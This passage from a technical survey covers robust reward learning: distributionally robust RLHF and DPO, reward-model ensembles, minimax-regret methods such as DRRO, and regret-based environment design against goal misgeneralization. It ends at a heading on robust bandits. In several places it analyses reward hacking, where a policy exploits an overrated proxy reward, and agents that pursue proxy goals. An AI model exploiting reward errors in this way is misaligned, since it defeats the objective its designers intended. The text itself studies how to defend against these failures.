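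They use two kinds of distance. With KL divergence, the opponent can only change how much each comparison in the dataset counts. With Wasserstein distance, it can alter the comparisons themselves, with larger changes counting as more distance. For a simple class of policies, they prove a bound on the error in the learned parameters that shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much at the usual statistical rate of $n^{-1/2}$. The error is measured from the best robust parameters, not from the parameters that would suit the eventual users.

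They trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on preferences from a reward model, then evaluated them on different objectives. Ordinary DPO got worse when the training and evaluation rewards differed, and both robust versions consistently did better. Simulated raters make the shift easy to control, but they are a limited stand-in for a change in the human population.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) makes DPO and each stage of RLHF robust to shifts in the prompts. It measures these shifts by *total variation*, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. For each small batch of data, the algorithm finds the most damaging weighting of the examples within the allowed distance, then uses it to update the model.

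Suppose eight comparisons in a batch of ten each have a loss of 0.2 and the other two each have a loss of 1.2, so the average loss is 0.4. With $\rho = 0.2$, the opponent moves a fifth of the total weight from the eight easy comparisons to the two hard ones. This doubles the hard comparisons' weight in the update from 20% to 40% and raises the weighted average loss to 0.6.

They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 400,000 comparisons and tested it on two other datasets. The robust reward models were more accurate on average, with a marked improvement on reasoning tasks. Robust versions of policy optimization and DPO also did better on unfamiliar data. The algorithms require only small changes to existing training code, a practical advantage over methods that need a classifier or a set of candidate rewards.

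Robust-statistics methods such as R³M and Hölder-DPO limit the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability, because those labels may be mistakes. DRO instead gives them more weight, because they may come from people or prompts that will be more common later. If residents who use wheelchairs make up 2% of the raters, DRO can protect their preferences, which a filter might delete. But if 2% of the comparisons are mislabeled, DRO amplifies the errors. The size of the loss doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the designer has to know something about where the data came from.

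DRO also protects only against shifts that its set includes. When Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović optimize the policy, the opponent chooses the prompts, but the learned reward remains fixed. A model that has found a way to fool the reward model on every prompt will score well under every distribution of prompts. (Wang and colleagues also use a Wasserstein set, but to limit regret.)

### Uncertainty as a change in the reward

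Developers can also protect against a faulty reward model by training several and comparing their scores to estimate uncertainty. The reward might then be the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) shows that all three are versions of one formula.

Let $p(r \mid x,y)$ be a distribution over the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. An opponent may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ but pays for the difference:

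$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}} = \inf_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)\Big\}.$$

The opponent's best choice is $Q^*(r) \propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability toward low rewards. Substituting it back gives

$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}} = -\beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Training can use this *effective reward* in place of the usual score. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the effective reward is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$, so uncertainty lowers it.

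A different starting point reverses the sign. Some researchers derive RLHF's objective by imagining that an answer with reward $r$ is "optimal" with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and asking which answers are likely given that they are optimal. Averaging this probability over an uncertain reward gives

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

which is $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$ for a normal distribution. Here uncertainty raises the effective reward, because the exponential gives more weight to the chance that the answer is very good than to the chance that it is very bad.

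The difference can decide which answer wins. With $\beta = 1$, a safe answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 1.875 under the robust formula, while a risky answer with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 0.5, so the safe answer wins. Under the other formula they score 2.125 and 4.5, so the risky answer wins.

Hahami and colleagues call the second version Bayesian, but it depends on the assumption about optimality. A Bayesian who maximizes expected reward minus the usual KL penalty would use $\mu$ without correction, for the same reason that the robot with an average lava value of zero took the shortcut. Uncertainty about the reward is therefore not enough to make an agent cautious, and the designer must also choose a worst-case criterion.

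The robust formula also helps compare the existing rules. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 3 points and two score it at −1, perhaps because they detect a flaw in it.

| Rule | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Average minus $\sigma^2/2\beta$ | 0.92 | −2.92 |
| Exact robust formula | 0.54 | −0.60 |
| Lowest score | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The exact formula approaches the average as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks. The variance penalty is accurate only if the scores are roughly normal. At $\beta = 0.25$, it gives the answer a lower score than any of the ten models did.

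Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the opponent and for the penalty that keeps the language model near its reference policy. This saves a parameter, but they acknowledge that the two have different purposes and needn't be equal. Their results are purely theoretical, but they help interpret an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who also tried an ensemble of five reward models in RLHF. The ensemble reached only 16.12 on the intended reward, against 15.97 for the reference policy and 16.32 for max-min training, and they concluded that ensembles alone aren't enough. But they averaged the five scores, which is the only rule in the table with no caution. A fairer test would have used one of the other rules.

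All the cautious rules rely on the reward models disagreeing where they are wrong. With only five models, the variance estimate is typically off by about 70%. Models trained on the same labels can also make the same mistake. If the residents beside the highway voted as a bloc for blocked ramps, ten reward models fitted to their votes might all score blocked ramps highly, and the penalty for disagreement would be close to zero.

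## The case for limiting regret instead of maximizing worst-case value

The cautious rules described so far evaluate a policy by its score under the worst plausible reward, even if no policy could have scored well under it. Suppose one candidate reward for the highway controller counts only engine noise, and the noise is terrible whatever the controller does. An agent that maximizes worst-case value will plan for that reward, although its choices barely change its score under it and greatly change its score under the other candidates. Regret excludes losses that no policy could have avoided, because it compares a policy with the best policy for the same reward.

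### Three plans and two rewards

*Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage described it in 1951, though he did not endorse it, according to Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. They apply the rule to an agent that knows how its environment works but knows only that its reward function lies in some set $U$:

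$$\min_\pi\; \max_{R \in U}\; \Big[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', R) - J(\pi, R)\Big].$$

If this quantity is 2, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than 2 points under any reward in the set.

Suppose a designer has three plans and two candidate rewards.

| Plan | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 | Worst value | Regret under reward 1 | Regret under reward 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
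| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Maximizing worst-case value selects C, which gives up 8 points under reward 1 to gain 2 under reward 2. Minimax regret selects A. If the designer can randomize, tossing a coin between A and B is better still, with an expected regret of 1.5 under either reward.

Minimax regret also doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero point of each reward. Adding 10 to every value under reward 2 changes the worst values of the three plans to 10, 7 and 2, so maximizing worst-case value now selects A instead of C. The regrets stay the same, because the best plan under reward 2 also gains 10 points.

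Minimax regret also depends on how the rewards are scaled. Multiplying reward 2 by ten doesn't change how it ranks the plans, but A, B and C are now worth 0, 10 and 20 under it. Their worst values become 0, 7 and 2, so worst-case value picks B. Their largest regrets become 20, 10 and 8, so minimax regret picks C. If the designer instead rescales each reward so that its best plan scores 1 and its worst scores 0, both rules pick B. Since minimax regret picked A on the original scale, each of the three plans minimizes the largest regret on some scale. Nothing in the two rewards shows which scale is right.

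Every method that considers several rewards has to choose how to scale them relative to each other. The correlation-based methods give each candidate reward a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The Bradley–Terry formula sets the scale by how consistently people choose, so a trivial difference that everyone notices can count for more than a serious one that raters disagree about.

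Another odd property of minimax regret is that adding a plan can change its choice among the existing ones. Suppose the designer discovers a plan D, worth 0 under the original reward 1 and 6 under reward 2. The largest regrets of A, B, C and D are now 6, 5, 8 and 10, so the rule picks B instead of A, even though the values of A and B haven't changed. Regret depends on the best available alternative, so a designer can't calculate it without knowing what that alternative could achieve.

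### Asking only the questions that matter

A designer can use regret to decide which facts about the reward are worth learning. Regan and Boutilier start with a range for the reward of every state-action pair and narrow the ranges with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular reward is at least 5. Each answer halves one range. Their method asks about pairs that have a wide range and that matter to the decision because either the current policy or the policy that would beat it by the most visits them often.

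They tested this on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, so each problem had 50 unknown rewards. On average, the method found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and proved a policy optimal after fewer than 100. It removed only 32% of the original uncertainty about the rewards. A simpler method that always halved the widest range removed 84% but reduced regret more slowly.

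In a more realistic test, the agent divided computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the pairs. When the agent planned for worst-case value instead, its questions covered about 68% of the pairs and it ended with worse policies. In the random problems, the regret method asked more informative questions, so its policies had better worst-case values than those of the method designed to maximize worst-case value, except near the start.

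Computing regret is harder than computing worst-case value. Standard methods for robust planning work backward one step at a time and let the opponent choose afresh at each step. For regret, this would let the opponent change the reward halfway through a task. Regan and Boutilier instead alternate between two calculations:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret over a short list of rewards.
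2. Find the reward in the whole set that gives this policy the most regret, and add it to the list.

The process stops when the second calculation yields no reward worse than those already listed. Exact search is practical only for small problems, but an approximation kept the average error well under 10%.

These results are encouraging for reward design because a designer may need to know surprisingly little about the reward to choose a good policy. But the experiments generated answers from the true reward, so every answer was correct. A single wrong answer from a person could exclude the true reward from the set, and the method would then prove the wrong policy optimal. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

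### Regret for language models

A language model has far too many possible answers for a designer to ask about each one. Wang and colleagues limit regret during RLHF with a method called *distributionally robust regret optimization* (DRRO). They begin with a distribution over reward functions, because users want different things. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the learned reward model. The distance measures the total change in the scores of all the answers to a prompt needed to turn one distribution into another.

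This set is simpler than it sounds. A policy's expected return depends only on the average reward of each answer, so the opponent might as well choose a single list of scores. If $\hat r_i$ is the reward model's score for answer $i$, the opponent may choose any scores $s_i$ with

$$\sum_i |s_i - \hat r_i| \le \delta$$

for each prompt.

Suppose the opponent spends its whole budget on raising the score of answer $i$. A rival policy that always gives this answer gains $\delta$, while the model gains only $\delta\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the probability that it gives the answer. The model's regret relative to that rival therefore grows by $\delta(1 - \pi_i)$. No other way of spending the budget does more damage, so the worst-case regret is

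$$\delta + \max_i\big(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i\big) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i.$$

The opponent picks the answer with the largest $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$, which is a high-scoring answer that the model seldom gives. An opponent that minimizes the model's value would instead lower the score of the model's most common answer, whatever its rank.

Wang and colleagues call the structure of the best policy against the regret opponent *water-filling*. The quantity $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$ falls as the model gives answer $i$ more often, and the best policy brings it down to a common level $t^\star$ for the leading answers. Every answer except the top one gets probability $(\hat r_i - t^\star)/\delta$, or zero if $\hat r_i < t^\star$, and the top answer gets the rest.

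For example, if three answers score 3, 2 and 0 and the budget is 2, the level is 1.5. The first answer gets 75%, the second gets $(2 - 1.5)/2 = 25\%$ and the third gets nothing. The table compares this with ordinary DRO, which maximizes worst-case value over the same set.

| Budget $\delta$ | Answer probabilities under DRRO | Answer probabilities under DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
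| 2 | 75%, 25%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 4 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 10 | 47%, 37%, 17% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Both methods spread their answers more widely as the budget grows, but DRRO still favors the answers that the reward model scores higher. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, DRRO gets at least as much true reward as DRO.

That theorem covers the case where the ranking is correct, which is when robustness is least necessary, because a model that always gives the top answer does better than either method. In reward hacking, the danger is that the top-ranked answer is a bad one that the reward model overrates. At a budget of 2, DRRO would give that answer 75% of the time and DRO 50%. DRRO loses less through unnecessary caution but relies more on the ranking.

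DRO and DRRO can also be compared on coverage. Suppose an answer makes up 1% of the reward model's training data and the best policy gives it 30% of the time. The regret bound for DRO multiplies the possible reward error by 30. The bound for DRRO depends on the difference between that policy and its plausible rivals. If the rivals give the answer 28% of the time, the multiplier for that answer is only 2, because an error in the answer's score affects all the policies almost equally. If the rivals never give it, the multiplier is still 30. DRRO's benefit is smallest when one policy exploits an error that its rivals avoid.

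### From the theorem to a training bonus

Developers can't list every answer to a prompt, so Wang and colleagues turn the solution into a bonus for sampled answers. They build on *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common training algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The adjusted score is

$$\tilde r_i = \hat r_i + \delta\,\sigma_i, \qquad \sigma_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i}{\tau}\right),$$

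where the $\sigma_i$ sum to 1. A low temperature $\tau$ gives nearly the whole bonus to the opponent's preferred answer, and a higher one spreads it out.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that both score 1, and the model gives the first 90% of the time. With $\delta = 4$ and $\tau = 2$, the first answer gets a bonus of 0.67 and the second gets 3.33, so training moves the model toward the second. Favoring a rare answer with a high score can make sense even though it could be exploiting an error, because the errors here can run in either direction. An answer's bonus also shrinks as the model gives it more often, so the model doesn't settle on any single high-scoring answer.

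Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so Wang and colleagues' implementation makes an important departure from the theorem by rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 within each group of 16 sampled answers, and rescaling the budget to match. They justify this by treating all answers as roughly equally likely, which they acknowledge is a heuristic. They also let the budget grow with the KL divergence from the starting model, because the reward model is likely to make larger errors on answers unlike the starting model's.

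### The language-model benchmark

Wang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on prompts from the HH dialogue dataset, using a smaller reward model as the proxy and a separate reward model as the judge. The table shows how much each method's highest judge score during training improved on the starting model's score, averaged over five runs. PPO, or *proximal policy optimization*, is an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict scores instead of comparing answers within a group.

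| Method | Peak judge score |
|---|---|
| DRRO with a shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| DRRO with the whole bonus on one answer | 1.17 |
| Five reward models, average minus variance | 1.00 |
| Five reward models, average | 0.94 |
| DRO | 0.79 |

The full version of DRRO did best, and ordinary DRO did worse than methods with no protection. The simpler version of DRRO also did worse than GRPO and PPO, so limiting regret was not enough without the other design choices. According to an appendix, DRO had a fixed budget, so its comparison with the full version of DRRO is somewhat uneven. The ensemble results include a test of a cautious rule, which the experiments on correlated proxies lacked. Subtracting the variance helped slightly, but both ensembles did worse than GRPO with a single reward model.

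The judge was less independent than the term "held-out" suggests. It was an existing reward model trained on the HH dataset, and Wang and colleagues never used its scores to update the language model. But it labeled the 20,000 pairs of answers they used to fine-tune the proxy, which raised the proxy's agreement with the judge from 73.6% to 85.7%. They also used its scores to choose the robustness budget and other settings, and the peaks they report are the points in training where those scores were highest. A developer who had such a judge could train the language model on it directly.

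The benchmark also left the usual safeguard, a KL penalty, out of every method's training objective, so the results don't show whether DRRO beats standard RLHF with a well-chosen penalty. The methods performed much more alike with a larger proxy that agreed with the judge on 95.2% of pairs. DRRO therefore seems most useful when the reward model is informative but has substantial errors, at least for a small model and an automated judge.

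### Choosing the training situations

Minimax regret can also protect against distribution shift if the opponent chooses the situation instead of the reward. In *unsupervised environment design*, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, a program called the adversary selects the situations in which an agent trains. Researchers call each situation a *level*, which might be a maze with a particular layout of walls, starting point and goal.

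An adversary that looks for levels with low returns tends to pick impossible ones. If walls surround the goal, every agent scores zero and learns nothing. An adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to pick such a level, because the best possible agent also scores zero there, so the regret is zero. The regret is also zero on an easy level that the agent has already mastered. This adversary therefore looks for levels that some agent could solve but this one doesn't.

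In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use minimax regret to reduce goal misgeneralization. In their main example, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. A mouse that learns to go to the corner does almost as well in training as one that learns to find the cheese. They call going to the corner a *proxy goal*, although the mouse is trained on the correct reward, not on a proxy for it. They call mazes with the cheese elsewhere *distinguishing* levels, because pursuing the wrong goal there can lower the return.

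Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, and training finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, that policy may pursue the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, because doing so in training loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, which lowers the average by at most $\alpha$. If distinguishing levels make up a share $\beta$ of deployment and pursuing the proxy goal loses more than $C$ in each, the policy's average return in deployment is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

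The second theorem is that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret solution is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return for any distribution of levels in the set. If the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, however rare the level was in training.

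Suppose 1% of training levels and 95% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and the wrong goal lowers return by more than 0.8 in each such level. An agent within 0.02 of the best average return in training could lose more than 0.76 in deployment, whereas an agent within 0.02 of minimax regret could lose at most 0.02. The first theorem shows only that ordinary training permits the wrong goal, so experiments are needed to find out whether a network actually learns it.

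### Cheese, dishes and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three grid worlds:

- *Cheese in the Corner* is the maze described above.
- *Cheese on a Dish* has a dish that usually holds the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- *Keys and Chests* rewards the mouse for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time.

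They compared three training methods. Domain randomization, the ordinary method, draws levels from a fixed distribution. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels from the same distribution, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. ACCEL also makes small changes to the stored levels and keeps the variants with high regret.

To estimate regret, both adversaries need a value for the best possible return in each level. One estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved there. The other uses a graph algorithm to calculate the true maximum, but this method would rarely be available in practice.

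Domain randomization produced goal misgeneralization until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The regret methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with any of these methods learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret avoided goal misgeneralization in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

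Longer training didn't close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization with 1.5 billion steps still did worse at the lowest shares than most regret methods did with 200 million. However, the regret methods took up to twice as long to run, because they had to play additional levels to estimate regret.

These thresholds depend on the agent's input. In Cheese on a Dish, the input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once, which made the wrong goal easier to learn. When both positions appeared once, even domain randomization was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. A designer of a real system may not know which features the system's input emphasizes.

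An adversary that minimized return failed as badly as the theory predicts. For most training distributions in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels it stored were impossible, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The resulting agents performed poorly even when the cheese was in the corner.

### Where the regret methods failed

The theorem guarantees protection at any share of distinguishing levels, but each regret method Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested failed in some world when that share was low enough. PLR can't replay a level it has never drawn. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls or the mouse's starting point but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed ACCEL to move the cheese, it prevented misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the original distribution. For this to work, the designer must think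 to make the cheese's position adjustable.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical regret estimator did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels have only three chests, so an agent rarely earns a high return in them by luck. If a mouse that hoards keys has never done well in a level, its best past return is low, so the estimated regret is also low and the adversary discards the level. ACCEL then fills its store with variants of levels that the estimator wrongly scores highly, so it also did worse than PLR, which is less flexible.

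In effect, the estimator can detect that the agent is behaving badly in a level only if the agent has already behaved well there. Using exact regret solved the problem, but calculating it took an algorithm that compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests. Nobody has such an algorithm for a task that people don't know how to do well.

### The reward in rare situations

The most important assumption for specifying objectives is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in just these corner cases. Their mouse was always rewarded for reaching the cheese, wherever the cheese was. If the designer had instead rewarded reaching the top left corner because the cheese was always there, a mouse that went to the corner would have had no regret in any level, so the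 adversary could not have exposed the error.

Regret training can even make the error worse. In the earlier example, the engineer forgot about lava, and the robot can take a three-step shortcut across it or a seven-step detour. Under the engineer's reward, which only counts steps, a robot that takes the detour has a regret of 4. An adversary that maximizes regret would therefore choose levels with lava on the shortest route and train the robot to drive through it. Ordinary training might never have included such a level, and the robot might have avoided lava by accident.

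The two uses of minimax regret therefore protect against different errors. Regan and Boutilier allow for an uncertain reward in a known environment, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for an uncertain environment with a known reward. A designer facing both problems would need an adversary that varies the level and the reward together, and would have to say which rewards are plausible in situations nobody has considered. (Low regret also doesn't reveal an agent's motive, since an agent that wanted only to be rewarded would have low regret too.)

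### When the largest regret can't be reduced

Minimax regret considers only the worst level, which is a problem if the agent can't improve there. Beukman, Coward and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped maze in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). The goal is at the left or right end, and the agent can't see which. The agent gains 1 point for choosing correctly and loses 1 for choosing wrongly. Guessing earns zero on average, while an agent that knew the answer would earn 1, so the regret is 1 and training can't lower it.

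Suppose the other levels are ordinary mazes with a maximum return of 0.9. An agent that never solves one still has a regret of at most 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing T-mazes. Among agents that guess in T-mazes, one that solves no other maze satisfies minimax regret as well as one that solves them all. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

One demonstration used a game in which one of 64 levers is correct. In some levels the agent can see the correct lever. In others it can't, and the stakes are ten times higher. PLR trained the agent almost entirely on the levels with hidden answers, where it could only guess, and the agent then failed even when the answer was visible.

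Their remedy applies minimax regret repeatedly:

1. Train the agent against the adversary until neither can improve.
2. Fix the agent's behavior in every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in the levels the adversary chose.
3. Remove those levels and repeat the process with the rest.

They prove that each round keeps the original limit on regret and never raises the maximum regret over the levels that remain. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, pulled the correct lever every time it was visible. In a simulated robotics task that mixed walking with an unguessable puzzle, a four-legged robot scored 257 when trained with ReMiDi and −50 when trained with PLR.

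ReMiDi requires checking whether a given sequence could have occurred in an earlier set of levels, which is easy in these games but may be impractical elsewhere. Beukman and colleagues also designed their tests to produce stagnation, and they concede that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that common regret estimates are inaccurate. If regret is measured against the best return an agent has ever achieved, a level that no agent can master may appear to have little regret. Better estimates, which Keys and Chests shows are necessary, could therefore make stagnation more common.

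The objection is more serious when the goal is uncertain. An agent that doesn't know which of two rewards is correct is in the same position as one that can't see which end of the T-maze holds the goal. In the example with plans A, B and C, even the best randomized choice has a regret of 1.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to agents that can't see all of a level, but the guarantee weakens by the difference between the smallest achievable maximum regret and the unavoidable regret in deployment. If one disputed choice makes a regret of 1.5 unavoidable, the theorem allows the agent to fall 1.5 points short where the right action is obvious.

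The language-model method avoids this problem because Wang and colleagues draw prompts from a fixed distribution, give the opponent a separate budget for each one and average the regrets. A prompt on which two groups of users want opposite answers resembles a T-maze, and an adversary free to choose the prompts might keep choosing that one. With a fixed distribution and averaging, a bad answer to any other prompt still raises the average regret, even though some regret on the disputed prompt is unavoidable.

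## The case for learners that assume every model is incomplete

The regret methods search over rewards or levels that somebody has specified, and their guarantees no longer hold if the real one is missing. Ordinary learning theory has the same weakness, because its strongest results assume *realizability*, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives the true hypothesis a prior probability of one in a thousand. The probability it assigns to the full sequence of observations is then at least a thousandth of what the true hypothesis assigns, however long the sequence gets, so its predictions can't stay much worse than those of the true hypothesis for long.

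Without realizability, the learner can become certain of something false. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, that 30% of drivers obey a new sign and that 70% do, but the true figure is 52%. After 1,000 drivers, of whom 520 obeyed, it favors 70% over 30% by about 500 trillion to one.

### Why the truth may be missing

More hypotheses would solve the problem with the sign, but some gaps are harder to fill. A learner can't contain an exact model of a world that includes the learner itself, or other agents as complex as it is. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* adds agents that modify themselves to these cases.

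Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe a form of model incompleteness called the *grain of truth* problem. Two neighboring cities might have traffic controllers that learn about each other, each assuming that the other follows some strategy in a class $H$. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in $H$ may be too complex to belong to $H$. If so, at least one controller is wrong to assume that the other's strategy is in $H$.

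The usual response is *agnostic learning*, which assumes nothing about the world and guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. This works for small classes, but in the bandit problems that Kosoy and Pathak study, regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies, so a trillion strategies contribute a factor of a million. In reinforcement learning, agnostic guarantees usually require an impractical amount of data.

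### One utility function and many probabilities

The alternative is to let each hypothesis leave some things unspecified, which requires a way to make decisions without exact probabilities. The standard example is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet that pays $100 on either color from the first urn more than the same bet on either color from the second. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because the chances of red and black add up to one, so at least one of the two bets on that urn has an expected value of $50 or more.

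A credal set does explain it. If the probability of red in the second urn can be anything from 30% to 70%, then each bet on that urn is worth $30 in the worst case. The rule is to choose the option $f$ that maximizes

$$\min_{P \in C}\; \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)],$$

where $C$ is the credal set and $u$ the utility function. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, proved that an agent's preferences fit this rule for some $u$ and $C$ exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Three are standard: the agent ranks all options consistently, its preferences have no sudden jumps, and it never ranks an option below another that is no better in any state of the world. The other two are more distinctive:

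- *Certainty independence*: if the agent prefers $f$ to $g$, it still does after mixing each of them, in the same proportions, with the same prospect whose value doesn't depend on the state of the world.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if the agent is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, it likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either.

Classical expected utility theory requires the first condition for mixtures with any option. Someone might object because of the second urn, where an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose a color wins with probability 50% whatever the urn contains. The mixture is therefore worth $50, although each bet alone is worth $30. Classical independence would give all three the same value, which ignores the benefit of hedging. A sixth axiom, that the agent isn't indifferent between everything, makes $C$ unique. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that their rule maximizes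 worst-case value rather than minimizing regret.

The size of the set matters a great deal. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that the rule treats every distribution in the set alike and excludes all others, so in the example it gives full weight to 30% red and none to 29%. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) describes a later generalization that also covers the "multiplier preferences" of robust macroeconomics. Those preferences resemble the effective-reward formula for uncertain reward models, in which the opponent is penalized for changing the distribution.

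Making the set of distributions as large as possible can also rule out learning from experience, as Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*. Suppose the set includes a distribution that assigns probability 1 to an urn holding exactly one red ball among 100. After 50 red draws in a row, with replacement, that distribution still gives the next ball a 1% chance of being red, so the worst case never improves. A learner therefore needs several hypotheses that each rule something out, and a way to choose between them.

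(Credal sets also have a use in ordinary prediction. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring one from several training datasets, to represent how the data might differ in deployment, and derives error bounds with and without realizability.)

### Robust bandits

In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees the result of only the one it chose. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version, now called *robust bandits*, in which a hypothesis $h$ gives each arm $x$ a credal set $h(x)$ of possible outcome distributions. The game goes as follows:

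1. An adversary picks the true hypothesis $h^*$ from a class $H$. The learner knows the class but not the choice.
2. In each round $t$, the learner picks an arm $x_t$.
3. The adversary picks any distribution in $h^*(x_t)$, and may take the whole history into account.
4. The learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from that distribution and receives the reward $r(x_t, y_t)$.

As in H-infinity control, the adversary is a device for representing whatever the designer can't predict. The best value that a learner who knew $h^*$ could guarantee in one round is

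$$V^* = \max_x\; \min_{P \in h^*(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_P[r(x,y)].$$

Regret over $T$ rounds is the shortfall from this value:

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big].$$

One of Kosoy's examples is a small city where one road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Each day the city sets the traffic lights at the two crossings, and its reward is minus the total waiting time. A hypothesis gives the expected number of leisure trips and of trips on the third road, but leaves open how many people choose the beach over the cinema. That choice may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

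Suppose the true hypothesis specifies 60 leisure trips and 20 trips on the third road. Each light cycle lasts 60 seconds, and no light can last less than 10 seconds. If the city gives leisure traffic 24 seconds of red at both crossings, the total wait is 12 minutes however the leisure trips divide, and no other setting guarantees a shorter wait. The best setting for a day when everyone goes to the beach would cut that day's wait to 7.8 minutes, but would raise it to 26.7 minutes if everyone went to the cinema instead. The learner has to discover the numbers 60 and 20, and its regret is measured against the 12-minute wait.

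This is a weaker standard than the usual one in adversarial problems, which compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a reason to accept the weaker standard: in some multi-step problems, regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps. They also observe that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that a learner with low regret does about as well as the best guarantee that follows from any true one. If $H$ also contained the hypothesis that everyone goes to the beach, and that hypothesis were true, the learner would have to approach 7.8 minutes.

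The learner still assumes realizability, meaning that some hypothesis in $H$ is true. But a hypothesis like "60 leisure trips" is much easier to get right than a full model of the residents.

### How fast and at what computational cost

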